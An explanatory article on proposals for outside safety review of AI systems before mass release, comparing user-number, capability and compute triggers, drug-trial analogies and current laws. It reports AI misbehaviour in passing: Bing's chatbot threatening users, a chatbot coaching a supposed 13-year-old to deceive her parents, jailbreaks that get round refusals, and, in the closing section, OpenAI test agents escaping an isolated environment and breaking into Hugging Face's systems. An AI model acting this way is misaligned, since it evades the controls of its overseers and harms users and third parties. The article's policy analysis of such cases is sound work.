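# Outside safety review before an AI system reaches tens of millions of users

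## What is being proposed

Outside safety review before mass release is an AI policy proposal that ties a company's duties to how many people use its system. Before a company offers an AI system to tens of millions of people, it would have to write an analysis of how the system could harm them, and someone outside the company would have to check that analysis. A tool with a thousand users could be released as research without that step.

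The proposal would require a developer to have a written safety analysis reviewed by outsiders before its AI system reaches tens of millions of users. The analysis sets out how the system could hurt people, how likely that is, and what the developer does about it. Reviewers who do not work for the developer examine the analysis and, where they can, the system itself. The number of users triggers the compulsory review, while other proposals use the amount of computation that went into training or a dangerous ability that shows up in tests. In 2023, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, urged the US Senate to adopt something similar.

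A trigger based on user numbers is awkward because nobody knows how many people will use a product until it is released, and the review is supposed to come first. So the rule has to either rely on a forecast (the system is meant for tens of millions of users) or set a user limit that a growing product may not exceed until someone has reviewed it.

### From a model to a mass product

A model is a trained network, a very large collection of numbers that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. People almost always use a model as part of a system, which adds the developer's standing instructions, filters on inputs and outputs, memory, tools such as web search, and an interface. One model can be part of many systems. ChatGPT is a system, and so is a homework helper that a small firm builds on a model it rents from OpenAI.

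OpenAI's "dots" show how much of a product can lie outside the model. They are agents, software that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse* (Forlini, 2026) describes how a dot takes assignments by text, Slack or Microsoft Teams, works through apps its owner has given it access to, and remembers past conversations and decisions. OpenAI built dots to ask before they change a password, permanently delete data or install software. A reviewer would need to test the whole system to check this safeguard, because testing only the underlying model would reveal a good deal about its abilities but very little about whether the safeguard works. The reviewer would then have to repeat at least part of the work for the next product built on the same model.

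Most new models start with internal testing. The developer's staff run evaluations, which are tests that measure what a model or system does under set conditions, and deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour. For a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, the developer usually also publishes a system card, its own report on the tests and safeguards. The developer then gives limited access, perhaps to a few chosen testers or to the subscribers to one expensive plan. General release opens the product to anyone who signs up. In a staged release, the developer widens access step by step and decides before each step whether to continue.

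OpenAI released dots in stages. At launch on September 29, 2026, they were available on the Pro plan, at $200 a month, and on Business Premium, but not in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. Forlini thinks strict privacy law there may have been a reason. On December 2, OpenAI added the Plus plan, which cost $20 a month at the time of the September launch, and opened those European markets (*Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*). The number of people who can now switch on a dot is not public. ChatGPT has more than 100 million paying subscribers, according to *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026). But OpenAI has not said how they divide between individuals and business seats, and the cheap Go plan is not listed among those that include dots. The number could well be in the tens of millions. If so, a change in eligibility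 was enough to take dots past the proposal's threshold about nine weeks after launch. The proposal would require an outside review between the September and December releases.

The product also keeps changing after general release. An assistant like ChatGPT runs on its developer's computers, so a change made there can reach every user with their next message, without anyone installing anything, and many people will not notice. OpenAI brought out GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model for developers, within two weeks of GPT-6 Sol, and by Forlini's count it launched more than 20 products on the same day. This central control lets a company repair a fault for every user within hours, but a new fault can spread just as fast. A reviewer's analysis that was accurate in September may describe a system that nobody is using by December.

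### How large the audiences are

The largest assistants passed tens of millions of users long ago. ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users, up from more than 900 million in February 2026, and Faisal calculates that roughly one in twelve of them pays. Google's Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in August (SiliconANGLE, *Google's Gemini AI app passes 1 billion monthly active users*, 2026), after gaining 350 million in a year (Rijo, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, 2026). For the other assistants, the most useful collection of figures is The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* (October 2026), which lists the companies' own counts alongside estimates from Sensor Tower, a firm that uses one method for every app.

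| Assistant | Company's own figure | Sensor Tower estimate, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 1.2 billion weekly, December 2026 | 1.1 billion monthly |
| Gemini (Google) | over 1 billion monthly, October 2026 | 662 million monthly |
| Meta AI | 1 billion monthly, May 2025 | not given |
| Grok (xAI) | 117 million monthly, March 2026 | not given |
| Claude (Anthropic) | none published | 245 million monthly |

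These counts measure different things. OpenAI counts weekly ChatGPT users, a stricter measure than the monthly counts its rivals use. But someone with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once, as OpenAI's own research acknowledges, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026). Meta AI and Gemini are built into products that people already had, such as WhatsApp and Android phones, so some of their users probably didn't seek out an assistant. In May, Google reported 900 million Gemini users, while Sensor Tower estimated about a quarter fewer.

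It also matters whether the user count refers to a model or a system. When OpenAI announced that it had passed a billion active users, the sentence CTV News quoted described the reach of "our models" and mentioned more than two million businesses. Companies that build on a rented model have their own users, whom a count of app users will miss. Such companies generate a lot of traffic. Rijo puts the traffic through the developer interface of Alphabet, Google's parent, at nearly 32 billion tokens (short fragments of text) a minute, up 40% in three months.

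How users are counted doesn't change whether the five assistants in the table qualify, since even the lowest figure is above 100 million. It would matter for a product near a threshold. If a law set the threshold at 50 million users, a product with 60 million by its maker's count and 45 million by an outside estimate would be above it on the first count and below it on the second. A product can also grow faster than a slow procedure can respond. Similarweb, another measurement firm, estimates that Claude's mobile app grew from 9 million monthly users in August 2025 to 157 million a year later. A regulator who checked once a year would have seen the app well below the 50 million threshold and then at about three times that number.

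A product's mass audience also differs from its first users. Over half of ChatGPT's active adult users now write mainly in a language other than English, most often Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). Relative growth since 2023 has been fastest in Africa and Asia and in poorer countries generally. Six months after signing up, people send 50% more messages a day than at the start and have tried twice as many kinds of task. OpenAI draws these findings from its own data and presents them as good news about access, which they may well be. They also mean that a safety trial among a few thousand English-speaking enthusiasts over a few weeks covers a minority of the eventual users and only the early part of their use.

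At the other end of the scale, a September 2026 *Fortune* headline described a 17-year-old high school senior with an AI startup and 1,000 users. ChatGPT's weekly audience is 1.2 million times as large. If a fault harmed one user in 100,000 each week, a rate chosen only for illustration, it would harm 12,000 ChatGPT users a week. At the startup it would harm about one person every two years, and the founder might never connect the harm with the software. This is the intuition behind letting the small tool count as research. The arithmetic assumes that both products fail at the same rate and that the harm doesn't spread beyond the user.

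### Analysis, check and permission

"Safety review" can mean the developer's analysis, an outsider's check of that analysis, or someone's permission to release the product. People often confuse these, but a law can require any one of them without the others.

A law that requires only a risk analysis makes the company write down the dangers, and may make it publish them, but nobody else has to read the analysis. The requirement still has some effect, because a company that has recorded a danger cannot easily claim later that it didn't know. A safety case is a demanding version of this analysis. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A system card is usually less demanding, since it reports what the developer tested and found but doesn't have to argue for any conclusion.

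Outside safety review goes by many names, which *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the US advocacy group the Center for Democracy and Technology, groups as third-party assessment. In such work, outside parties "assess, evaluate, audit, or verify AI models or systems". The Center expects this to reduce conflicts of interest and add expertise that an internal review lacks. It also warns that evaluations often fail to measure what assessors want them to, and that it is hard to foresee how people will use or misuse a system in different settings. The second warning applies more strongly to a product for the general public than to one built for a single trade.

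The value of an outside review depends on what the reviewer may see. A reviewer might read a document the company has written, run new tests on the finished system, or go through internal records. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko interviews Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks documents alone are nearly useless, however many a company provides, and that auditors mainly need access to people. Strictly speaking, an auditor checks a developer's claims or conduct against a stated standard. Krywko reports that no standard yet exists for a rigorous audit of a frontier model, so much of what is called auditing is closer to expert investigation.

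The power to permit a release is separate from the power to review its safety. A government could require a licence for release and grant it on proof of insurance, without any safety analysis. Safety review without the power to block a release is easier to find. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier AI companies. In Krywko's account, evaluators at Anthropic would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and could publish their findings, subject to some redactions. The powers he lists do not include a veto over releases. Under those terms, the company could still release a product that the evaluators had publicly called unsafe.

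Under the two-sentence proposal, "someone outside the company would have to check", but it is unclear whether the system must also pass. If it need not pass, the pressure on the company comes from publicity, customers and perhaps courts, and the reviewer needs little more than access and the freedom to speak. If it must pass, the reviewer can hold the system back, and somebody has to decide what counts as passing, how long the reviewer may take and where a company can appeal. Supporters of the proposal can disagree about all of that, and an objection to giving a reviewer this power is not automatically an objection to a review whose findings are only made public.

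### Where things stand in December 2026

Outside testing of frontier models is now common, but most of it is voluntary, on terms the developer accepts, and release seldom depends on the result. The US government's early access to leading models also rests on a formally voluntary framework. Pressure for firmer requirements is growing. The Center for Democracy and Technology found proposals for third-party assessment in state and federal bills, executive actions and the industry's own plans.

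Supporters of outside review before mass release argue that a small defect causes great harm when a billion people use the same system, and that the company profiting from the launch should not be the only judge of whether the system is ready. Others would decide which systems need review by what they can do, not by how many people use them. In their view, a model that can break into computer networks needs scrutiny even if only a hundred people have access to it, while a popular app that tidies up emails may need none. A third group would let companies release products and correct them in use. They say that the faults that matter mostly appear once real people are using a product, and that delay harms the people it would have helped.

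## The case for outside review before mass release

The case for outside review starts from how many people a company can expose to a new system in a single day. Marcus and Michelle Rempel Garner, a Canadian member of parliament, made this case in *Is it time to hit the pause button on AI?* in February 2023, when Microsoft's new Bing chatbot was in the news for threatening its users. They thought governments could leave the companies to sort themselves out, ban the new systems, or allow "controlled AI research" while pausing large-scale releases until an effective safety framework existed, and they chose the pause. They had in mind a chatbot "rapidly rolled out to hundreds of millions of customers", a release any company could make overnight with virtually no oversight.

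Marcus took the idea to the US Senate that May. In his opening statement, printed in *Senate Hearing 118-037*, he asked for independent scientists to get access to systems before wide release, "as part of a clinical trial like safety evaluation". When Senator John Kennedy pressed him for details, Marcus said he wanted a safety review like that of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the US. If a company is going to introduce something to 100 million people, he said, "somebody has to have their eyeballs on it" (Fox News, 2023).

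The other two witnesses wanted different triggers. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested licensing and testing for models above "a threshold of capabilities". Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted rules for particular high-risk uses. Altman also called independent audits "very important", so he and Marcus agreed that outsiders should look at the most important systems, though not on which systems those were.

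Marcus (2023) contrasted small tools with mass products most clearly in *Replies to Senate Queries*, his written answers to senators. He wrote that small research deployments should face "minimal requirements (e.g. simple registration)". For a large-scale deployment, the company would have to submit a safety case to outside experts, who could ask for more data and further safeguards. He wanted the same approach for driverless cars and fleets of robots that meet the public, and he also wanted audits after release. He didn't set an upper limit for a small deployment. The figures he used in 2023 were 100 million and "hundreds of millions", so a threshold in the tens of millions is stricter than any he named.

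Marcus also wanted the outsiders to have real power. In the *New York Times Magazine* interview *How Do We Ensure an A.I. Future That Allows for Human Thriving?*, Marchese (2023) asked him how anyone could know all the risks of such a new technology. Marcus said that nobody could, and that this was part of the problem. He gave OpenAI some credit for a system card that listed a dozen risks, but the company had never argued that the benefits outweighed them. Before a widespread release, he said, "let's have somebody decide". This would require companies to get permission to release, which goes further than a published opinion. He added that it wasn't clear how anyone would make the decision, and three years later this is still a weakness of the proposal.

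At the hearing, Senator Josh Hawley proposed the simpler approach of letting people sue. Marcus answered that litigation can take a decade or more and that nobody knew which existing laws covered AI. He wanted to keep lawsuits available without relying on them. The delay matters a great deal for a product with 100 million users, because a court can compensate people harmed in the first year but can do little to prevent that harm.

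### Marcus's position in 2026

Marcus has consistently called for review before release, but he has changed what would trigger it. In 2024, while promoting his book *Taming Silicon Valley*, he told Hendrix (2024), in *Gary Marcus Wants to Tame Silicon Valley*, that companies should have to test risks and benefits before they release systems widely. He thought the best thing Congress could do was create an expert agency, because senators can't study the data on every new model any more than they can for every new weight-loss drug. He didn't expect Congress to do it soon. At a talk in Seattle that year, which GeekWire covered, he asked for FDA-like approval of any new form of AI with "considerable risks". There he based the trigger on danger and didn't mention how many people would use the system.

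In September 2026, Marcus publicly opposed a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would ban superintelligent AI. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) called a permanent ban too broad, though he was open to a temporary pause and still wanted an AI agency. As a better model, he quoted a text by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk. It would let companies develop systems of greater combined intelligence, generality and autonomy only after satisfying "a capable independent authority" that they could control those systems. Work well below the frontier could continue.

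Aguirre's text and the user-number trigger would cover different systems. Under Aguirre's text, a company would need permission for a powerful model that no customer ever uses, while a mediocre companion app with 50 million teenage users could launch without it. Marcus said he liked the wording for the question of a pause, which he treated separately from regulating more immediate risks. So he hasn't dropped the earlier idea of a user threshold, but his statements supporting it mostly date from 2023.

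Two weeks later, Marcus (2026) returned to Hawley's question in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*. He objected to investors who call for liability as though it were an argument against regulation, and pointed out that commercial aviation has both. The US government by then had a framework for testing frontier models and deciding which ones companies could release. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) protested that almost nobody knew what was in it. A secret review is still an outside review, but the people who will use the system can't judge whether it was any good.

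Gary Marcus's public tone has sharpened. He said self-regulation is "not enough" in PBS News' *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026). A week later, Moriarty (2026) reported his warning that the technology would lead to deaths, in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*. Shibu (2026) reported in *He Helped Create Modern AI* that Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern AI, now also wants an FDA-style approval system. Constantin (2026) reported in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a standards body to vet frontier models before release. The White House has taken the opposite position, at least officially. Its outgoing AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, ruled out formal licensing in July, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA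 for AI'* (2026).

### The drug-trial model

When supporters say "FDA for AI", they usually mean the sequence of trials more than the agency. Marcus told TechCrunch in the week of the Senate hearing that a company would run a trial, discuss the risks and benefits, run another trial, and release at large scale only if the benefits seemed to outweigh the risks.

Drug makers test new drugs in phases, after first testing them in the laboratory and on animals. In the US, the maker sends those early results and a trial plan to the FDA, which has 30 days to object. Phase 1 usually involves 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers, and is meant to find a safe dose. In phase 2, the maker tests whether the drug seems to work, and what side effects appear, in up to several hundred people with the disease. Phase 3 involves roughly 300 to 3,000 patients and can last for years. Researchers normally assign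 these patients at random to the new drug or to a placebo or the existing treatment, so that they can attribute a difference between the groups to the drug. The company applies for approval only after these three phases. In phase 4, once the drug is on sale, the maker follows thousands more patients to detect harms too rare or too slow to appear in the earlier trials.

Most drug candidates fail before approval. By the FDA's rough figures, about 70% of drugs move on from phase 1, a third from phase 2, and 25–30% from phase 3. Many fail because they don't work, not because they hurt people. Still, their makers believed in all of them enough to pay for trials, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on a developer's confidence in its own product.

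The comparison between drugs and AI is loose in places. A drug is a fixed molecule with a stated purpose, such as lowering blood pressure, and reviewers can check whether it achieves that. A general assistant has thousands of purposes, from homework help to grief support, and its maker alters it every few weeks. Reviewers would have no single benefit to weigh against the risks, which is a large part of why Marcus couldn't say how anyone would decide. The feature of drug testing that carries over best is that the number of people exposed grows only as evidence comes in. With ChatGPT, people were exposed before the evidence came in. Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* cites an estimate of 100 million users within two months of launch, more than 30,000 times the size of a large phase 3 trial.

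Critics reply that such a system would stifle the industry. Marcus told The Deep View, a podcast, that the FDA's existence hasn't made drug companies quit. That's true, but it doesn't show how many useful drugs arrived late or never, and those delays are central to the case for releasing first.

### What makes a small trial research

The proposal would let a tool with a thousand users count as research, but in medicine a small number of participants has never been enough for that. Medical researchers must tell people what the experiment is and what might go wrong, and get their consent. They watch participants closely through scheduled visits and must record anything that goes wrong. An ethics board with no stake in the result approves the plan beforehand. Participants can leave at any time, and in large trials a separate committee reviews the results as they come in and can recommend ending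 the study early.

Marcus and Rempel Garner cite thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects around 1960, as an example of what can happen when oversight is loose. The American part of that story is relevant to what counts as "research". The FDA never approved thalidomide as a sedative, because its reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for better evidence. Meanwhile, the company that wanted to sell it had distributed tablets as an investigational drug to more than a thousand doctors, who gave them to nearly 20,000 patients. Many of those patients did not know they were part of an experiment. In 1962 Congress tightened the rules and began requiring consent for trials of new drugs.

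For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 people, hiding some posts with positive words from one group and some with negative words from another. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published the results in 2014 as *Experimental Evidence of Massive-Scale Emotional Contagion Through Social Networks*. People who saw fewer positive posts then wrote about one fewer positive word per thousand words.

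The study measured its effect well, with random assignment, a control group and an enormous sample, but it handled consent and oversight badly. The researchers treated accepting Facebook's data policy at sign-up as informed consent. Users didn't know about the experiment, so they couldn't withdraw from it. Cornell University, where Hancock worked, decided that its ethics board didn't need to review the project because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. Federal research rules mainly cover federally funded work, so they didn't apply to Facebook. The journal later published an expression of concern about consent and the chance to opt out.

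If review were required only above tens of millions of users, Facebook's experiment would have been exempt, and so would a chatbot used by 600,000 lonely teenagers. For a small release to count as research, its maker would have to tell users that the product is experimental, track what happens to them, give them a person to contact, and be ready to switch it off, as researchers do. Marcus's "simple registration" requires none of this. A better defence of his light rule is that a small tool can only hurt a small number of people. That is a reason not to spend a reviewer's time on the tool, but it doesn't protect the thousand people who use it.

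The Facebook paper also makes the argument from scale, noting that even so small an effect, spread over all of Facebook, would have changed hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day in early 2013.

### What a thousand unharmed users can tell us

If a company tries its product on 1,000 people and none of them comes to serious harm, it can calculate how much risk that result rules out.

If the true rate of serious harm is *p*, each user has a 1 − *p* chance of escaping harm, and the chance that all *n* users escape is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. At any higher rate, a trial without harm would happen less than one time in twenty, so if a trial of *n* users finds no harm, we can rule out higher rates with the usual 95% confidence. Statisticians call this 3/*n* limit the rule of three.

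With 1,000 users the upper bound is about 3 in 1,000. Among 50 million users, that rate would mean 150,000 people seriously harmed.

| Users in the trial, none seriously harmed | Highest rate still plausible | Harmed among 50 million at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 | 1,500,000 |
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 150,000 |
| 3,000 (a large phase 3 drug trial) | 1 in 1,000 | 50,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 500 |

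These figures are upper bounds, and the true number could be zero. But if the only evidence is 1,000 unharmed users, neither the company nor anyone else can rule out 150,000 injuries. To lower the bound to 1 in 100,000, the company would need about 300,000 users with no serious harm, or about 474,000 if one of them was seriously harmed.

A fault that seriously harms 1 user in 100,000 will harm no one in 99 out of 100 trials of 1,000 people. It will seriously harm about 500 people when the product reaches 50 million users.

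Drug regulators reason the same way. According to the international guideline on how many patients a maker should study before approval, if 100 people take a drug for a year without a serious adverse event, the true one-year rate of such events is probably no higher than 3%. Regulators accept such a loose bound partly because doctors keep reporting side effects after approval, and partly because patients with a disease stand to gain a lot. A healthy person offered a new chatbot may have less to gain.

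The rule of three depends on assumptions that suit pills better than chatbots. One is that cases are independent, meaning that harm to one user doesn't make harm to another more likely. But all the users of an assistant share the same software, so a bad update can hurt many of them at once. A month without trouble before an update is no evidence about the month after it.

The trial users must also resemble the eventual users, and early adopters often don't. If serious harm falls mainly on 14-year-olds, a trial that admits only adults is unlikely to reveal it, however many people it includes.

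Harm also has to be noticed to be counted. In a drug trial, a nurse phones patients who miss appointments. A chatbot company sees only the text of conversations, so a user who follows bad medical advice and ends up in hospital looks the same in its data as one who lost interest. If the company notices only one serious harm in ten, then seeing none among 1,000 users supports an upper bound of 3 in 100, not 3 in 1,000. For 50 million users, that raises the upper bound from 150,000 people seriously harmed to 1.5 million.

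Each of these failures makes the trial's results look more reassuring than they should. Errors could also go the other way, for instance if early users push a product much harder than ordinary people will, but these failures seem more likely for a consumer assistant.

### People in crisis among the users

Even a small percentage of ChatGPT's users is a large number of people. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's Responses in Sensitive Conversations* that about 0.07% of users in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had some 800 million weekly users at the time, so these percentages represent roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people every week, with some overlap possible.

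In a given week, a trial of 1,000 randomly chosen users would have about a 50% chance of including nobody with signs of psychosis or mania, and about a 22% chance of including nobody with signs of suicidal planning. Even a careful company could therefore run a small trial and never see how its product behaves with the people it could hurt most. Among 50 million users, about 35,000 would show signs of psychosis or mania each week, and about 75,000 would show signs of suicidal planning.

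These numbers measure prevalence, meaning how many users are in a certain state, though critics of AI companies sometimes quote them as a count of victims. About 5% of American adults have serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, according to the federal government's household survey, so any product with a huge audience will have many of them among its users. Some may turn to ChatGPT because they are already in distress and it is the middle of the night. The conversation may help them, make no difference, or make things worse, and a count of conversations can't show which. OpenAI also warned that such conversations are rare and hard to detect reliably, so the percentages could shift as its methods change.

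The company can affect how the system responds. OpenAI built a test from more than 1,000 conversations about suicide and self-harm, chosen because they were difficult. By its own scoring, a newly updated GPT-5 gave the desired kind of answer 91% of the time, against 77% for the previous version. Because the test used hard cases, the previous version's 23% failure rate can't be used to estimate how many of the 1.2 million people received a poor answer. But that version was already in mass use when OpenAI compared it with the new one. Supporters of outside review would like such comparisons made before a release, by people with no launch date to meet.

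Finding out whether a product causes harm requires comparing people who have it with similar people who don't, as phase 3 drug trials do with a control group. An AI company could do much the same by giving a random part of its waiting list access first and following both groups, with their consent.

### Other ways that size matters

Supporters of review have several reasons to think that one product with 50 million users is riskier than 50 products with a million users each. The argument so far doesn't distinguish between the two cases because it treats harm as something that happens to users one at a time.

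A flaw in a widely used AI model gives the same wrong answer to everyone who asks the same question, and a friend they check with may be using the same model. Doctors also make errors about drug interactions, but they make different ones, so a patient who asks a second doctor may well get a better answer. Senator Richard Blumenthal said at the 2023 hearing that people were already asking chatbots about drug interactions.

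A mass release also reaches people, such as children, whom nobody would recruit for an early trial. Marcus told the senators that a system already available to millions of children had coached a tester posing as a 13-year-old girl on how to deceive her parents so she could go away with a 31-year-old man. In his written answers, he admitted that he didn't see how the technology of the time could fully avoid such responses without excluding users below a certain age. A review could at least have established, before children started using the system, that nobody had solved this problem.

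Some of the harm falls on people who don't use the system. Marcus and Rempel Garner mention a science-fiction publisher that had to suspend submissions because of a flood of machine-written stories. Releasing a story generator to only a thousand people would hardly have affected the publisher. In *Taming Silicon Valley*, Marcus compares such harms to pollution, which a company passes on to everyone else without paying. Users' consent doesn't cover harm to other people, and a trial that follows only users won't detect it.

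Mass release is also hard to reverse. Marcus told the Senate that with social media, many bad decisions "got locked in" before anyone acted. People build routines around a product, schools and employers adapt to it, and the company comes to depend on the revenue. Fixing a product can also hurt its users. When Replika, a company that offers chatbot companions, changed its policies in early 2023, some users suffered acute emotional distress, according to Marcus and Rempel Garner. A company could write to each of a thousand attached users, but with 50 million users, any change to the product's personality will reach a great many people who have come to rely on it.

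Making products safer doesn't remove the case for outside review, because the number of people harmed is the rate of harm multiplied by the number of users. If a developer makes its assistant ten times safer while its audience grows tenfold, the same number of people get hurt, though many more presumably benefit.

### If small trials cannot clear a product

The same arithmetic can also be used to argue against outside review. If 1,000 unharmed users are weak evidence of safety, a reviewer who studies a 1,000-person trial can't certify that a product is safe for 50 million people. A critic could conclude that review before release gives only the appearance of a safety check, and that only mass use can show whether a product is safe.

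Reviewers can search for rare events instead of waiting for them to occur. They can write the conversations most likely to go wrong and run thousands in an afternoon, which drug testers can't do with patients. They can also find problems without statistics. If a company has no plan for what its product should do when a child describes abuse, a single reviewer can spot the gap by reading the safety analysis.

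The rest of the answer is staged release. Suppose a company may expand only tenfold at a time, and only after a stage in which nobody came to serious harm. If *n* users were unharmed, the rate of serious harm is probably below 3/*n*, so the plausible ceiling among the next 10*n* users is 30 people harmed. That ceiling is the same for a step from 1,000 to 10,000 users as for a step from a million to 10 million. For a jump from 1,000 to 50 million, it is 150,000. The 95% confidence applies to each step separately, and the earlier cautions about shared faults and unnoticed harms still hold, but the difference is large enough to be clear even from rough numbers.

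Expanding in stages delays the full release. Going from 1,000 users to 50 million in tenfold steps means completing five stages first. At a month each, that takes five months, while ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million people in two. Supporters would call that a modest delay for a product that may be used for decades, but it looks more serious if the maker replaces the product every few weeks, unless small changes can skip most of the stages.

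The simple version of the rule, which allows no serious harm, would also stop every popular product once it reached about a million users. At OpenAI's 2025 rate, about 1,500 of those users would show signs of suicidal planning each week, and some of them would come to serious harm whatever the software did. Beyond that size, the evidence has to come from comparison groups, and someone has to judge how much harm is acceptable for how much benefit.

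## The case for judging by capability instead of user numbers

The case for basing review on user numbers assumes that total harm is the rate of harm multiplied by the number of users. This doesn't hold for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because one user could do enormous harm. People who worry mainly about harms of this kind want dangerous abilities to trigger the review.

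*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made the best-known early case for judging by capability, less than two months after Marcus spoke to the Senate. Its 24 authors included academics, policy researchers, and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They wanted rules for broadly trained models that might do severe damage, for instance by letting a non-expert produce a chemical weapon, by hacking on a catastrophic scale, or by deceiving the people meant to control them. They didn't think any 2023 model could do this, but they wanted governments to start preparing.

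One reason to judge by capability was that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly. Overall performance usually improves fairly smoothly as models get larger, but a particular skill can appear suddenly. Anderljung and colleagues gave the examples of unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, though they noted that other researchers dispute these jumps. Abilities also turn up after release. Users discovered that models solve problems better when prompted to think step by step, and a model with a calculator or a search engine can do things it can't do alone. A developer may therefore release a model without knowing that it has a dangerous ability.

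Misuse is also hard to prevent after release. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but people keep finding wordings that get around the refusals. Harmful requests are often hard to tell from legitimate ones, since a propagandist and a company's press office may ask for much the same text.

Finally, a model can spread beyond the people its developer chose to give it to. In February 2023, Meta let researchers apply for access to the weights of its LLaMA model, the numbers that make up the trained network. Within a week, people had posted the weights on several websites. OpenAI could limit ChatGPT to a thousand people, but nobody can limit, or even count, the users of a model that anyone can download, so a rule based on user numbers is hard to apply to such a model.

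Anderljung and colleagues concluded that rules should apply during development as well as at release. They wanted outside experts to examine the models, and the assessed risk to determine whether and how a company releases one. They agreed with Marcus about bringing in outsiders, but not about when. They also warned that licences could entrench a few large companies, some of which employed members of the group, and that regulators who depend on the industry for expertise may end up favouring it.

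### Why laws count computation

A law that applies to "models with dangerous abilities" is circular, because someone has to test a model to find out whether the law requires a test. Developers would also like to know whether the law will cover a model before they pay to train it. Anderljung and colleagues admitted that there was no rigorous way to tell in advance whether a planned model would be dangerous.

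Training computation offered a way round this. The unit is a single operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each parameter (one of the numbers in the network) and each token of training text:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with a trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens of text would take about 10²⁶ operations. A model with a tenth of the parameters would take about 10²⁵ on the same text. The developer chooses the model's size and the amount of text before training starts, so it can work out whether the law will apply.

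Anderljung and colleagues suggested 10²⁶ operations as a possible threshold. Models that take more computation to train tend to have broader and deeper abilities, and a company that can afford so much computing can probably afford to comply with the rules. But computation is only a stand-in for ability, and it becomes less accurate as training methods improve. Suppose, for illustration, that better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability every year. After three years, 10²⁶ operations would produce a model that once would have taken eight times as many, so lawmakers would have to lower the threshold to 1.25 × 10²⁵ to keep covering the same abilities. Anderljung and colleagues thought a formula could adjust the threshold automatically, using new models' scores on standard tests.

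They also considered covering any model that looked more capable than the best one already shown to be safe. The threshold would rise as more capable models were shown to be safe. But a smaller model with a new algorithm or better data might be more dangerous than a larger one, and a regulator might not be able to tell from the plans.

A computation threshold also misses specialised models. Anderljung and colleagues cite researchers who used a narrow drug-discovery system to search for toxic molecules and got more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. Anderljung and colleagues left such systems to other laws. They also assumed that powerful models would stay expensive to build. They wrote that if millions of people could build one, governments might have to concentrate on how people use the models.

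### The thresholds in current law

The EU AI Act sets the lowest of the main thresholds and has no revenue test. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model faces stricter rules if it has "high impact capabilities". A model is presumed to have them if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate models below that line on wider criteria, including the number of users (EY, 2025).

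California's 2025 law, SB 53, sets a threshold ten times higher. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Every developer of such a model must publish basic information when it releases the model and report critical safety incidents. Developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their assessments of those risks.

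New York's RAISE Act, as amended by the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses the same two tests. The act isn't in force yet. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendments in March, and they take effect on January 1, 2027 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

The revenue test in California's law spares small companies paperwork, but it has little to do with danger. A start-up with a very capable model and hardly any customers would face only the lighter duties. Revenue also depends partly on how many people use a company's products, so the test is partly an indirect measure of audience size. The legislators conceded in the law that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future and may need further legislation. They told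 state officials to recommend any changes to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027.

These laws also require less than the proposal for outside review would. In California, a large developer must describe its approach to using third parties and disclose how far they were involved in assessing a new model, but it seems the developer could comply without involving any. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, studied twenty jurisdictions outside the US and China and found that only the EU had a binding requirement for model developers to carry out evaluations.

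### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models, an internal research prototype and GPT-5.6 Sol, could hack. It ran them as agents in an environment meant to be isolated from the internet, with some safeguards switched off to show the models' full abilities. The agents got out, and between July 11 and July 13, according to OpenAI's technical report, they broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

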